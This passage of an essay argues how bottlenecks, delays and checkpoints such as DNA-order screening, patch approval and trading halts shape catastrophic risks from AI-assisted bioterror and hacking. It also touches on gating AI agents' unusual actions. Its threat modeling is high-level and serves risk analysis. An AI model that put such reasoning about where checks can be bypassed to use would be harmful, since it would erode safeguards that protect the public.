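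Many harms also require a long series of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe, including biological attacks and cyberattacks, step by step from the first hazard to the final harm. Jones acknowledges that a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus might need a laboratory and that most attempts would probably fail, but he replies that the terrorist could have AI design a hundred viruses. Each design would still need laboratory work before anyone could try it.

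Amdahl's law limits attackers too. If a plot takes 24 months and 18 of them are laboratory work, AI that completes the rest instantly makes the plot only 1.33 times faster. But AI can raise the chance of success much more than the speed. Suppose the plot has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. All ten succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI makes five of the steps certain to succeed, the plot's chance of success rises to one in 32, even though the other five steps are as hard as before.

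Defenders can stop an attack by blocking one essential step. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous sequence. The attacker therefore needs the company's approval, and this check still works if AI speeds up all the other steps, provided the attacker has no other supplier.

Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps to block than biological attacks. According to a column on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand financial news site, a hacker needs to find only one flaw and can use AI to attack instantly and at scale, while institutions can't match that speed and scale in their response. Intruders may still have to move undetected from the first computer to the one they want, but software can do much of that work. Jones's warning therefore applies more strongly to hacking.

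### When a delay gives time to correct mistakes

A slow step protects people only if it comes before the harm and someone uses the delay to look for problems. The two months of follow-up that the FDA wanted for the Covid-19 vaccines met both conditions, because most people had not yet received a dose and researchers were watching for side effects. When a contract sits unread in a manager's inbox for ten days, the delay meets only the first condition, and the contract would be just as safe if the manager read and signed it on the first day.

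Waiting for approval sometimes increases risk. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck in cyber defense has moved from finding such flaws to fixing them fast enough. A patch can break other software, so engineers have good reason to test it before they install it. But attackers can use the flaw while the patch waits for approval, so an organization that shortens the wait may be safer.

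A deliberate pause can protect people from a fast process. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. Automated trading can make a fall worse within minutes, and the halt gives people time to find out whether the cause is bad news or a faulty program. Because halts are rare, they disrupt little trading, whereas a 15-minute wait before every trade would make the market almost useless. A company could similarly let AI agents work without approval until they attempt something unusual or hard to reverse.

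The delays in growth models are different, because nobody designed them as safeguards. After Jones and Tonetti's February talk, Princeton (2026) summarized the hopeful view that weak links might delay explosive growth by 75 years, which could give humanity time to deal with inequality and AI's existential risks. The delay helps with inequality, because AI can't replace most workers until it can do most of their tasks, but it helps much less with hacking. The economy may grow slowly because robots can't yet rewire old buildings, but that doesn't stop an attacker from shutting down a power grid.

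Even when the delay comes before the harm, it helps only if someone uses it. In slides from February, Jones proposes preparing during the years before AI transforms the economy, and considers it easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion, on AI safety. He doesn't expect AI companies to spend enough by themselves, because they are racing one another and others would bear some of the harm from the risks they create.
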